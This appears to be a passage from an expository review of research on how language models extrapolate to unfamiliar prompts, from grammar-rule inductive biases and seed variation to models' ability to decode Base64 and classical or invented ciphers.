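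The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures. It is still impractical as a compressor, because its weights take up 140 gigabytes and each dataset was only one gigabyte.

Chinchilla's predictions generally improved as it read more of each piece, so it was learning about the data from the prompt. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. This regularity takes few bits to describe, so a predictor weighted towards simple rules would find it quickly, while a model that used only the overall frequencies of characters in English text would not.

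The small Wikipedia model did not do this. Its loss on images was about 17 bits per byte, more than twice that of a uniform guess and almost as high as its loss on random bytes. It was also a transformer, so any bias toward simple rules that the basic design provides was not enough to produce the behavior. Chinchilla was much larger and was trained on far more varied text, and the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. Delétang and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that some websites in Chinchilla's training text contained images or audio encoded as text.

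In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues tested language models on patterns of arbitrary symbols. In one example, the prompt shows "5 3 0" becoming "3 5" and "7 6 1" becoming "6 7", and the model has to change "4 8 5" in the same way. The right answer is "8 4", because the rule swaps the first two digits and drops the third. For a harder test, they used 800 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another. They wrote the grids as rows of digits.

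An instruction-tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, solved 85 of the puzzles. The researchers then replaced each digit with a random token from the vocabulary, so 8 might become "falls" and 6 might become "+#". The model still solved 44 on average. On a second set of patterns, which a program generated for the study, its accuracy fell from 75% to 58% with random tokens. PaLM, a Google model, scored 74% on these patterns with the original symbols.

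Some of the puzzles may have been in the training data, but the model couldn't have memorized the versions written in random tokens. The results therefore suggest that it was using the pattern itself to some extent. Replacing the symbols throughout a prompt should have little effect on an ideal predictor, because the underlying rule stays the same and the change adds only a short list of substitutions, but the model failed about half of the puzzles it had solved with the original symbols.

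The nearest-task view can explain the successes too. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that human text is full of series in which every item follows the same pattern, and that a large model could learn a fairly general mechanism for continuing them. Continuing a pattern would then be a familiar task, even with new symbols. This weakens the contrast between the two views. A model that has learned to continue patterns of any kind still has to select among the patterns that fit, and the nearest-task view doesn't specify which one.

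### Simple in which language?

The main objection to the view is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined in the 2030s.

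In English, "all emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because "grue" needs a definition that mentions a date. But another language could have "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them "all emeralds are grue" would be the shorter statement.

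Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness. An interpreter lets a program written in one general-purpose language run in another, so the two languages' measures of complexity differ by at most a constant, roughly the interpreter's length. The choice of language matters little for ordinary prediction, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the predictor's total loss over the whole corpus. But it can determine the answer to an impossible prompt. If predictors A and B take 100 and 110 bits in one language, they might take 118 and 95 in another. The odds would change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of A to about 8 million to 1 in favour of B, and no amount of training data would correct them.

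Mészáros and colleagues define complexity relative to a fixed universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Their theory predicts a definite response to "abaa" only once someone has chosen the machine, and the training data don't determine which machine to choose.

A rule's length in Python is a poor guide to how easily a transformer will learn it. For example, a very short program can check parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of a's, by storing one bit and flipping it at every a. But parity is difficult for transformers, and the ones Mészáros and colleagues trained did worse than an older kind of network on languages that require it. Goldblum and colleagues explain that a transformer performs a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from running many simple algorithms.

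One reply is to measure simplicity in a programming language suited to transformers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed one called RASP-L, whose programs turn a sequence into another of the same length and cannot contain loops or branches. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

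According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the results of Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. Transformers extended counting, sorting and finding the most common item to longer inputs. They had difficulty with parity and addition, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. Copying was easy if no token was repeated and hard otherwise, though repetition would hardly matter in a Python program.

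This reply isn't circular, because Zhou and colleagues could judge whether a task was simple by writing a program for it, without training a network to see if it learned the task. They also used the conjecture to improve performance, and their transformers were the first trained from scratch to generalize strongly to longer inputs on parity and addition. Their measure of simplicity also made the right prediction about transformers in one case where a measure based on the degree of a polynomial made the wrong one.

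If the architecture determines which rules are simple, changing it should change which rules a model extends. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* tested a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems. The repetition supplies the loops that RASP-L lacks, and parity, addition and copying all have short solutions in the extended language. The looped models generalized to longer inputs better than the other models tested.

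These experiments concern small algorithmic tasks in which a new prompt is a longer version of a familiar one. To predict how a base model will respond to a home-made cipher, someone would have to write each candidate response as a RASP-L program and compare the programs' lengths. They would also have to account for what the model learned from its training text, because a procedure it learned for another purpose may be easy to reuse even if its program is long.

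## Which rule wins when the training data fit several

Researchers can find out which rule a network extends without measuring the length of any program. They train the network on data that two rules explain equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, illustrate the idea with an invented word. If a teacher points to a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", the word could equally mean "triangle" or "blue object". A learner who then calls a red triangle a blick shows an inductive bias towards shape.

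Their main experiment uses English questions. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "doesn't", to the front. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule, which English speakers follow, is to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
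| The newts who don't fly do see my yak. | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? |

The networks are trained to form questions only from statements on which the rules agree. Statements like the one about newts who don't fly also appear in the training data, but always with the marker for copying a statement unchanged. Such a statement followed by the question marker therefore has zero probability under the training distribution, although every part of it is familiar.

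The example comes from a long debate in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children all learn the hierarchical rule, even though they rarely hear the questions that would show which rule is correct. He concluded that humans must have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

### What each view predicts

If training doesn't determine the response, the rule the model follows should depend on things the loss doesn't measure, such as the type of network or the random seed. These experiments can't refute that view, because any result is consistent with it, but they can show how much the rule varies in practice.

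A model that relied only on overall word frequencies would ignore the statement when choosing the first word of its question. The statements use four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't), and each test statement contains two of them. If all four were equally common, such a model would start about half of its questions with an auxiliary that isn't in the statement. Most of the networks McCoy and colleagues tested started with one of the statement's auxiliaries more than 98% of the time, so they were using the prompt.

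That figure also counts against a strict version of the nearest-task view. The networks had only copied statements of this type, so the most similar familiar task was copying, and a copy would start with "the". In a looser version, the network can reuse its procedure for forming questions, but this version doesn't specify which of the two procedures it has learned. The simplicity view predicts that the rule that is simpler for that type of network will win consistently.

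### Six artificial languages

Mészáros and colleagues measured rule extrapolation in six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. Each prompt breaks one rule, and the score is the share of completed strings that obey the other. They trained transformers, LSTMs, xLSTMs and Mamba models. The LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, and xLSTM and Mamba are newer designs that also carry a running memory. A fifth design, a simple linear model, was too weak to learn the languages. The scores are averages over five seeds.

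| Training strings | Rule tested | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| Some b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| Some a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket, properly nested | Square brackets paired and nested | 12.7% | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
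| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired but not always nested | Square brackets paired | 12.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The results for $a^nb^n$, in the third row, are the easiest to interpret. All four networks completed legal prompts correctly and had almost the same loss, between 0.019 and 0.022. But their scores on impossible prompts ranged widely, from 29.6% for Mamba to 65.7% for the transformer. The chance level of 15.4%, which a model would score by giving every token equal probability, is too easy to beat. Mamba did barely better than the linear model, which ended every string immediately and scored 27.5%.

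The transformer's 6.7% on strings of b's followed by an even number of a's is much weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the transformer also failed on legal prompts. It produced an even number of a's on those only 15.8% of the time, even though its loss was close to the LSTM's (0.039 compared with 0.037). Guessing would score about 50%, so the failure was more systematic than that. The runs may also have differed widely, since four at zero and one at 79% would produce almost exactly the reported average and spread on legal prompts.

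The way Mészáros and colleagues measured accuracy affects all of these figures. They report the highest accuracy each network reached, which favours networks whose scores fluctuate during training. This may partly explain why their transformer scored higher on $a^nb^n$ than the 43.7% that Reizinger and colleagues found. They also evaluated only completions that ended, and had the networks always choose the most probable next token. When they instead sampled tokens from the model's probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

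The division between the languages otherwise mostly held. When each design used the best of several optimizer settings, LSTMs still did best on the two languages that require an even number of a's, and transformers did best on the others. Larger transformers did not do meaningfully better on the even-number languages. These results are further evidence that a rule's simplicity depends on the network.

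It is also unclear whether making the numbers of a's and b's equal is the right rule for a prompt like "abaa". In a pilot study, 14 people saw three examples of $a^nb^n$ strings and then completed prompts that no such string could begin with. They made the numbers equal 41.5% of the time. They had far fewer examples than the networks, which saw all 128 legal strings of up to 256 letters.

### How the network and the training loss affect grammar

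McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained older types of networks that read the whole statement into memory and then write the question. They tested several designs with 100 random seeds each. The scores below are the median share of test questions that started with the main clause's auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Attention lets the network look back at individual words while it writes, and in this study it selected those words by position.

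| Network, with attention by position | Standard version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, which keeps its memory values between −1 and 1 | 78% | 54% without the limit |
| LSTM, which has no such limit on part of its memory | 5% | 43% with the limit |

GRUs and LSTMs are similar, and engineers often treat them as interchangeable. The researchers suggest that unlimited memory values make it easier to count words, which makes a rule about word order easier to learn. A detail with no apparent connection to grammar therefore had a large effect on which rule the network followed.

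A second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, tested whether any design had a general preference for hierarchical rules. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". Only networks built around the correct tree structure of each sentence preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

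The loss for these networks covered only the output sentence, whereas a language model's loss covers every token. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared these two training methods and three others in transformers trained from scratch. On English questions, transformers trained to predict every token followed the hierarchical rule in 76% of test cases on average. No other method averaged more than 60%, even after the researchers varied the networks' depth and width. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule when trained to predict every token, but not when trained to predict only the output.

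Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network which must predict whole sentences benefits from learning their structure, and can then use that structure to form questions. Next-token prediction can itself therefore be a source of inductive bias. But on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, some transformers did just as well when the loss covered only the output.

### Longer training can change the winner

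Earlier studies had concluded that transformers prefer linear rules. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that many of these models would have switched to the hierarchical rule with more training. They trained language models of five depths, with ten random seeds per depth. At the point where earlier researchers would have stopped, average accuracy on the test cases was below 40% for questions and below 50% for verb tenses. With longer training, the averages at the best depth reached about 80% and several runs became almost perfect, long after accuracy on familiar sentences had levelled off.

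Success also depended on depth, with most runs succeeding at intermediate depths and very shallow or very deep models rarely or never doing so. Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to short training and unsuitable depths, but this can't be the full explanation. Ahuja and colleagues tried depths from 2 to 16 layers and trained with every method for the same number of steps, and the other methods still did worse than next-token prediction on English questions.

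Ahuja and colleagues also examined a model partway through training, when it followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of test questions. They switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words, without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a network that always followed the hierarchical rule, while switching off another left one that always followed the linear rule and still got every familiar question right. The same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so it was probably finding rules the model had learned.

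Both smaller networks persisted through most of training, even as the full model came to follow the hierarchical rule more often. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear one. So a model trained on ambiguous data may contain several rules at once, and its response to an unfamiliar prompt depends on the balance between them.

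### Other sentences in the training data can decide the rule

Which rule wins often depends on a part of the training data that contains no questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions the same and varied the statements that the model had to copy. They trained small transformers on next-token prediction, with 50 seeds for each dataset.

When the copying task was absent, or contained only statements whose extra clause, if any, came at the end, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. This is strong evidence that the success rate is below 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would include at least one success about 95% of the time. When all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak", most runs learned the hierarchical rule.

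Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to what a next-token predictor needs for each kind of sentence. When the extra clause comes at the end, each verb directly follows its subject, so the model can predict the verb from the word before. When a clause interrupts the sentence, the model has to keep track of the main subject until the main verb. A network that tracks sentence structure to do this can use the same structure to form questions. This fits the simplicity view if simplicity applies to the training data as a whole, because a linear rule for questions makes the network little simpler once it needs the structure for other sentences.

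Mixing the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Accuracy on the test questions swung up and down while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed constant. Runs that stabilized ended at either 0% or 100% on the test questions, and with some mixtures the random seed determined which. With only one kind of statement, models learned a rule without a gradual transition. Qin and colleagues think competition between rules also explains the late switch that Murty and colleagues saw.

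The variety of the copied statements had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among statements with a clause in the middle. With fewer than five structures, the models followed the hierarchical rule for structures they had seen but not for new ones, much as the nearest-task view predicts. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably applied the hierarchical rule to both seen and new structures. When 99% of the copied statements favoured the linear rule, more variety made models settle on that rule instead, so variety promotes general rules but doesn't determine which one a model learns.

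### Whether the simpler grammar wins

To test the simplicity explanation, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars for a small set of English sentences and calculated a Bayesian score for each grammar. The prior penalises grammars with many symbols and rules, and the likelihood measures how well a grammar predicts the sentence types in the data. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The total score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the prior and the likelihood, and values closer to zero are better.

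| Grammar | Prior, 120 sentence types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all the sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any category can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar has the best total score. It needs 38 rules to cover all the sentences, while a linear grammar needs 63, even though the linear rule looks simpler for a single verb. With 12 types, the grammar with no structure has the best total score. Transformers trained on the varied data followed the hierarchical rule, and those trained on the narrow data showed no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. Both results are roughly what the scores would suggest.

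However, the calculation counts each sentence type once, whereas the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences. The linear grammar predicts the data slightly better, by about 0.19 nats per sentence, so it would overtake the hierarchical grammar after about 1,300 sentences. By 50,000, the list of sentence types would score best. Bayesian reasoning over the full training set would therefore favour memorization, but the transformers did not simply memorize. The scores support the simplicity view only if networks give much less weight to repeated sentence types than Bayes' rule does, and comparing two datasets can't establish that.

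Changing the architecture can also make a different rule win. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers trained on logical tasks often learn a simple function that fits the examples but extrapolates badly. Adding an attention mask, which limits the information each part of the network can use, was often enough for near-perfect extrapolation on true-or-false tasks. Suitable starting weights could create a similar bias, but only the mask reliably preserved it during training.

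### Runs that differ only in their seed

The best-known early demonstration of variation between runs used BERT, which is not a next-token predictor. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but their accuracy at recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor" ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

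Models disagree more when the pretraining seed also varies. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of models agreed on 88% of the difficult examples in the same test set if they came from the same pretraining run, and on 82% if they came from different runs.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how the 100 BERT models fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that relies mostly on word overlap. Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the two groups occupy separate low-loss regions in the space of possible weights.

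*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found similar groups in 79 small transformers that learned question formation through next-token prediction. All were perfect on familiar data, but some followed the linear rule and others the hierarchical one. The same study trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but in the wrong order. Most models either accepted nearly all of these strings or rejected nearly all of them.

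A small third group of models accepted any test string that started with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on the training data, where it would have mislabelled half of the invalid strings. The researchers suspect that the models learned it as a shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a model's response to a strange prompt can come from a rule it no longer uses for ordinary prompts. The simplicity view doesn't predict this, because the full behaviour requires two rules and a way to switch between them.

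All the models in this group had one layer and no weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Adding weight decay made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to count parentheses, but two-layer models more likely to check the nesting. If weight decay pushes networks towards simpler solutions, as researchers often assume, which solution is simpler depends on the number of layers.

Models trained with different random seeds are most likely to learn the same rule when the data or the architecture strongly favors one. Without interrupted sentences in the training data, none of Qin and colleagues' 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. No one-layer model learned to check nesting, and the LSTM scored 100% with every seed on strings of b's followed by an even number of a's. The outcome is much less predictable when two rules compete, as with mixed statements. On $a^nb^n$, the standard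 deviation between seeds was 16 percentage points for the transformer's score and 21 for the LSTM's.

In these unstable cases, the average score across runs can differ from the score of every individual run. An average of 75% might mean that three quarters of the runs follow a rule perfectly and the rest never do. A small number of runs can also hide the split. If each run were equally likely to end up with either rule, five runs would all agree in one experiment out of 16.

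Very different architectures seem to share some biases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested five designs, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, on sequences such as moves in the board game Othello. All five were worse at distinguishing two positions if the same moves were legal in both. Next-token prediction may encourage this, since a model can predict which moves are legal next without distinguishing such positions.

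It may be possible to predict which rule a trained model will follow from its internal workings, even when its loss gives no indication. In the study of parentheses, some attention heads responded to violations of the nesting rule in familiar strings, and models with such heads usually applied that rule to the test strings. The heads did not always cause this behavior. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns in models with one common type of head, those models followed the nesting rule more often. The patterns still helped predict, before any test on unfamiliar strings, which rule a model would follow.

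## Whether skill with Base64 and ciphers comes from exposure

A coded message can have familiar content even if the encoded text looks unfamiliar. For example, it might decode to a simple question about the capital of Finland. To answer correctly, a model must have some way of getting from the encoded text to the question. Testing a model on the same message in different codes helps researchers learn where that ability comes from.

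The four views imply different results. If training leaves the response open, models that predict ordinary text equally well could handle a strange code very differently. A model that falls back on common text should write a plausible message with little connection to the real one. A model that looks for the nearest familiar task should do well on codes that are common online and treat a new code as one of them. A model that extends the simplest rule that fits should learn an invented code from a few examples, as long as the code is as simple as the common ones. GPT-4's success with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and its failure with nearly all other shifts favour the nearest-task view, but this evidence covers only one family of ciphers and one old model.

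Almost all the evidence on decoding comes from instruction-tuned models. The main exception is a study of how a very small base model processes Base64 internally.

### How Base64 works

Base64 represents any data with 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". A computer stores "Cat" as three bytes of eight bits each. The encoder splits these 24 bits into four groups of six, reads each group as a number from 0 to 63, and replaces each number with its character from a fixed table.

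$$\underbrace{01000011}_{\text{C}}\;\underbrace{01100001}_{\text{a}}\;\underbrace{01110100}_{\text{t}}\;\longrightarrow\;\underbrace{010000}_{\text{16: Q}}\;\underbrace{110110}_{\text{54: 2}}\;\underbrace{000101}_{\text{5: F}}\;\underbrace{110100}_{\text{52: 0}}$$

Base64 turns "Cat" into "Q2F0". Each letter's bits are split across two neighbouring six-bit groups, so changing one letter can change two characters, as when "Cut" becomes "Q3V0". The result also depends on a letter's position, so adding a space before "Cat" gives "IENhdA==", where the equals signs are padding.

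The tokenizer complicates this further because it splits the string by common runs of characters, not by Base64's groups of four. "Cat" becomes "Q2F0" and "Cot" becomes "Q290". A tokenizer that joins neighbouring digits would put the 2, 9 and 0 of "Q290" into one token, but the F in "Q2F0" keeps the 2 and the 0 apart. A model may therefore receive quite different tokens for two words that differ by one letter.

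### How much encoded text models have seen

Base64 is very common online. Web pages use it to embed images and fonts, and *Faster Base64 Encoding and Decoding Using AVX2 Instructions* (2017) estimated that browsers load billions of pages containing it every day. That figure counts page visits, so it doesn't show how much Base64 ends up in training text, but collections of source code certainly keep some. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a filter that removes a file only if it contains a run of more than 1,024 Base64 characters or if runs of at least 64 characters make up more than half the file.

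A model learns little about reading encoded English from an encoded image. Tutorials that print a sentence next to its encoding are probably more useful, as the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* argues. If a page contains "Cat" and then "Q2F0", a predictor that guesses evenly among the 64 characters has a loss of 6 bits per character, or 24 bits in total, while one that can encode the word it has just read has almost no loss. The post describes training as filling in masked words, but the argument applies equally to next-token prediction.

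ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, is also common online. A new message in Base64 or ROT13 is therefore only mildly novel, because the string is new but the format is familiar. Success with such messages can't show how a model would handle a code it has never seen.

### Base64 features in a small base model

Researchers have found direct signs of this exposure in a one-layer base model. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear on one kind of text. When they allowed 512 features, one responded to Base64. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

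Of the three features, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. After a single-digit token, the digit feature gave much less support to further digits. This makes sense even in a random string, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature responded to Base64 that encodes readable text. The researchers' first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

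A second model, trained from a different random seed, developed a very similar Base64 feature. The two features' activity on the same text was correlated at 0.85. The seed evidently made little difference here, unlike with prompts such as "abaa".

These features raise the probability of more Base64, which is what a base model should predict after a string of it. The result also fits the version of the common-text view in which a model falls back on text that is common given what it recognises. But it is evidence only that the model recognises Base64, because a model could learn that "ICAgICAg" belongs to one type of Base64 without being able to decode it.

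### Reading and writing Base64

Chat models can sometimes answer a Base64 question as well as decode it. *LLMs Understand Base64* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini answered an encoded version of "What is the capital of Finland?", but that models sometimes only decode the message, reply in Base64 or refuse. The post suggests that instruction tuning may explain why they usually answer. This is plausible, since a base model is not specifically trained to treat a decoded question as a request. Decoding accuracy is therefore a better guide than answering to what next-token training contributed, although later training may have improved decoding too.

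*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, measured encoding and decoding separately from answering. Models had to encode and decode 1,700 strings, 50 from each of 34 types of text ranging from common words to secret keys. They worked without tools or written reasoning, except that GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting because its interface doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off entirely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a perfect result 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Many failures were close, and accepting answers that were at least 95% similar to the correct one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 91.6%.

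Small models could handle little besides familiar words, which suggests that they had memorised common encodings. On a harder test, using strings of about 130 random characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% perfectly and decoded 58% perfectly. Base64 encodes characters in groups of up to three, so 130 characters take 44 groups. If errors in different groups are independent, a 42% success rate implies an accuracy of about 98% per group ($0.98^{44}\approx0.41$).

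*Base64Bench* concludes that the models' skill is at least partly algorithmic. They can't have memorised the random strings. But each output character depends on at most two neighbouring input characters, and there are only $62\times62=3{,}844$ pairs of letters and digits, so a model could have memorised a table of these pairs and still be unable to use a slightly different encoding. Shuffling Base64's 64-character alphabet would distinguish the two explanations, because the procedure would stay the same but the memorised pairs would be useless.

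More recent models seem to decode standard Base64 easily. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, another common encoding.

### Memory, probability and written steps

Shift ciphers are better suited to separating the sources of a model's skill, because every shift follows the same rule but some shifts appear in training data more often than others. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model decode single words encoded with each of the 25 shifts. The words ranged from common ones, such as "mariner", to nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". Each had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in tokenization could not easily explain the results.

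Without written steps, GPT-4 scored zero on shift ciphers at most shift sizes. When it decoded the message in writing, one letter at a time, its accuracy averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect when the task used numbers instead of letters and kept the same rule.

A statistical analysis of the letter-by-letter answers confirmed that the word's probability, the shift's frequency online and the number of places to count each had a separate effect. For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction.

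The written letters did not always match the final word, and these mismatches make the effect of memory visible. The table is based on GPT-4's answers to 100 words of each kind.

| Shift and type of word | All written letters correct | Final word correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26% | 53% |
| 13, common words | 16% | 70% |
| 4, nonsense words | 21% | 8% |
| 13, nonsense words | 16% | 26% |

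GPT-4's written letters were less accurate for a shift of 13 (ROT13) than for a shift of 4, but its final words were more accurate. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could also decode a ROT13 word directly, without going letter by letter, and use the result to correct mistakes in the letters. With a shift of 4, it often corrected its mistakes when the answer was a common word. When the answer was nonsense, it got the letters right 21 times but wrote a different final word in 14 of those cases.

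The steps helped only when GPT-4 wrote out the letters. When it was told to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level without steps. Putting many errors into the prompt's worked example made little difference. Apparently the example showed the format of the answer, and GPT-4 had learned how to decode during training. This supports the nearest-task view, at least for a cipher that the prompt names.

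### Common codes and invented ones

Comparing common codes with invented ones is informative only if they are about equally difficult. One of the closest comparisons uses Pig Latin, a word game that adds endings such as "ay". McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five variants that differ by a single letter, and only in words that begin with a vowel. The researchers always told the models which variant to use and gave an example. Accuracy at translating into Pig Latin was still higher for variants that were more common online. Accuracy at translating back did not vary significantly between variants, probably because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

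In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared well-known ciphers with three they had devised. They used nine methods to encrypt 262 short texts, such as a sentence about a passport holder. Each prompt gave three examples of original and encrypted text without naming the method, and an answer counted as correct only if every character was right. The table shows some of their results. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model like o1, and the other two are ordinary chat models.

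| Cipher | Origin | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | well known | 38.2% | 83.2% | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| Atbash (alphabet reversed) | well known | 3.1% | 75.2% | 58.8% | 79.0% |
| Text written backwards | well known | 25.2% | 63.9% | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | well known | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| WordShift | invented | 8.4% | 39.1% | 8.4% | 29.9% |
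| ParityShift | invented | 1.1% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| DualAvgCode | invented | 0.0% | 5.0% | 24.1% | 50.4% |

All four models did better on ROT13 than on any invented cipher. The fairest comparison is with WordShift, which Li and colleagues rate only one level harder than ROT13. In the paper's example, WordShift moves the first three letters of each word to the end, so "Peter" becomes "erPet". Every model scored less than half as well on WordShift as on ROT13.

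However, exposure can't explain every result in the table. Vigenère is a famous cipher, but hardly any model could decode it. o1 did better on two of the invented ciphers than on reversed text, which is familiar and simple. Its best result on an invented cipher should be read cautiously, because that cipher, DualAvgCode, is based on a puzzle that OpenAI published when it introduced o1. Models with little exposure to a cipher can evidently make some progress if they reason first, but they don't clearly do better on simpler ciphers.

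In a further experiment, Li and colleagues named the algorithm in the prompt to separate finding the rule from applying it. DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 points, o1-mini 14.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.3. So DeepSeek-R1 could apply many rules it had failed to infer from three examples. This counts against the strong form of the simplicity view, in which the examples should have been enough.

The models also relied on how probable the message was. They often wrote a synonym that fitted the sentence instead of decoding each character. Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, which made guessing harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%.

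In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 texts with nine published methods and asked models to explain their reasoning as they decoded them. Two of the methods, Morse code and Bacon's cipher, can be decoded by looking up letters in a short table. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with five A's and B's. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 96% of the texts in Morse code and GPT-4o decoded 81%, but neither decoded any in Bacon's cipher. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Morse code multiplied the number of tokens by 6.9 and Bacon's cipher by 7.9.

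Maskey and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to exposure, since Morse is far more common online. But Morse puts a space after every letter, while their Bacon texts have no spaces between letters, so a model has to count off groups of five across token boundaries. The researchers also limited outputs to 1,536 tokens, which left little room to work through a text that averaged 760 tokens. A version of Bacon's cipher with spaces between the letters would be a better match for Morse.

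Their broader conclusion, that models can decode only methods found in their training text, goes beyond the evidence. They didn't test any invented ciphers, and they assumed how common each method was instead of counting. Their results for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, also suggest that reasoning can make up for some lack of exposure. Given one example of each method, it decoded 90% of texts encoded with a shift of 3 and 88% of those encoded with the less common Atbash. Under the same conditions, GPT-4o decoded 90% of the shift texts and 17% of the Atbash texts.

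Models could sometimes decode a message without naming the method, and the benchmark scored the two separately. When GPT-4o named a method, it was right 95% of the time on average, but without examples it identified only 38% of cases. One example per method raised that to 68%. Models also often decoded messages only partly. For example, Gemini turned a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 into one about "the construction of blue box9" but got the rest of the sentence right.

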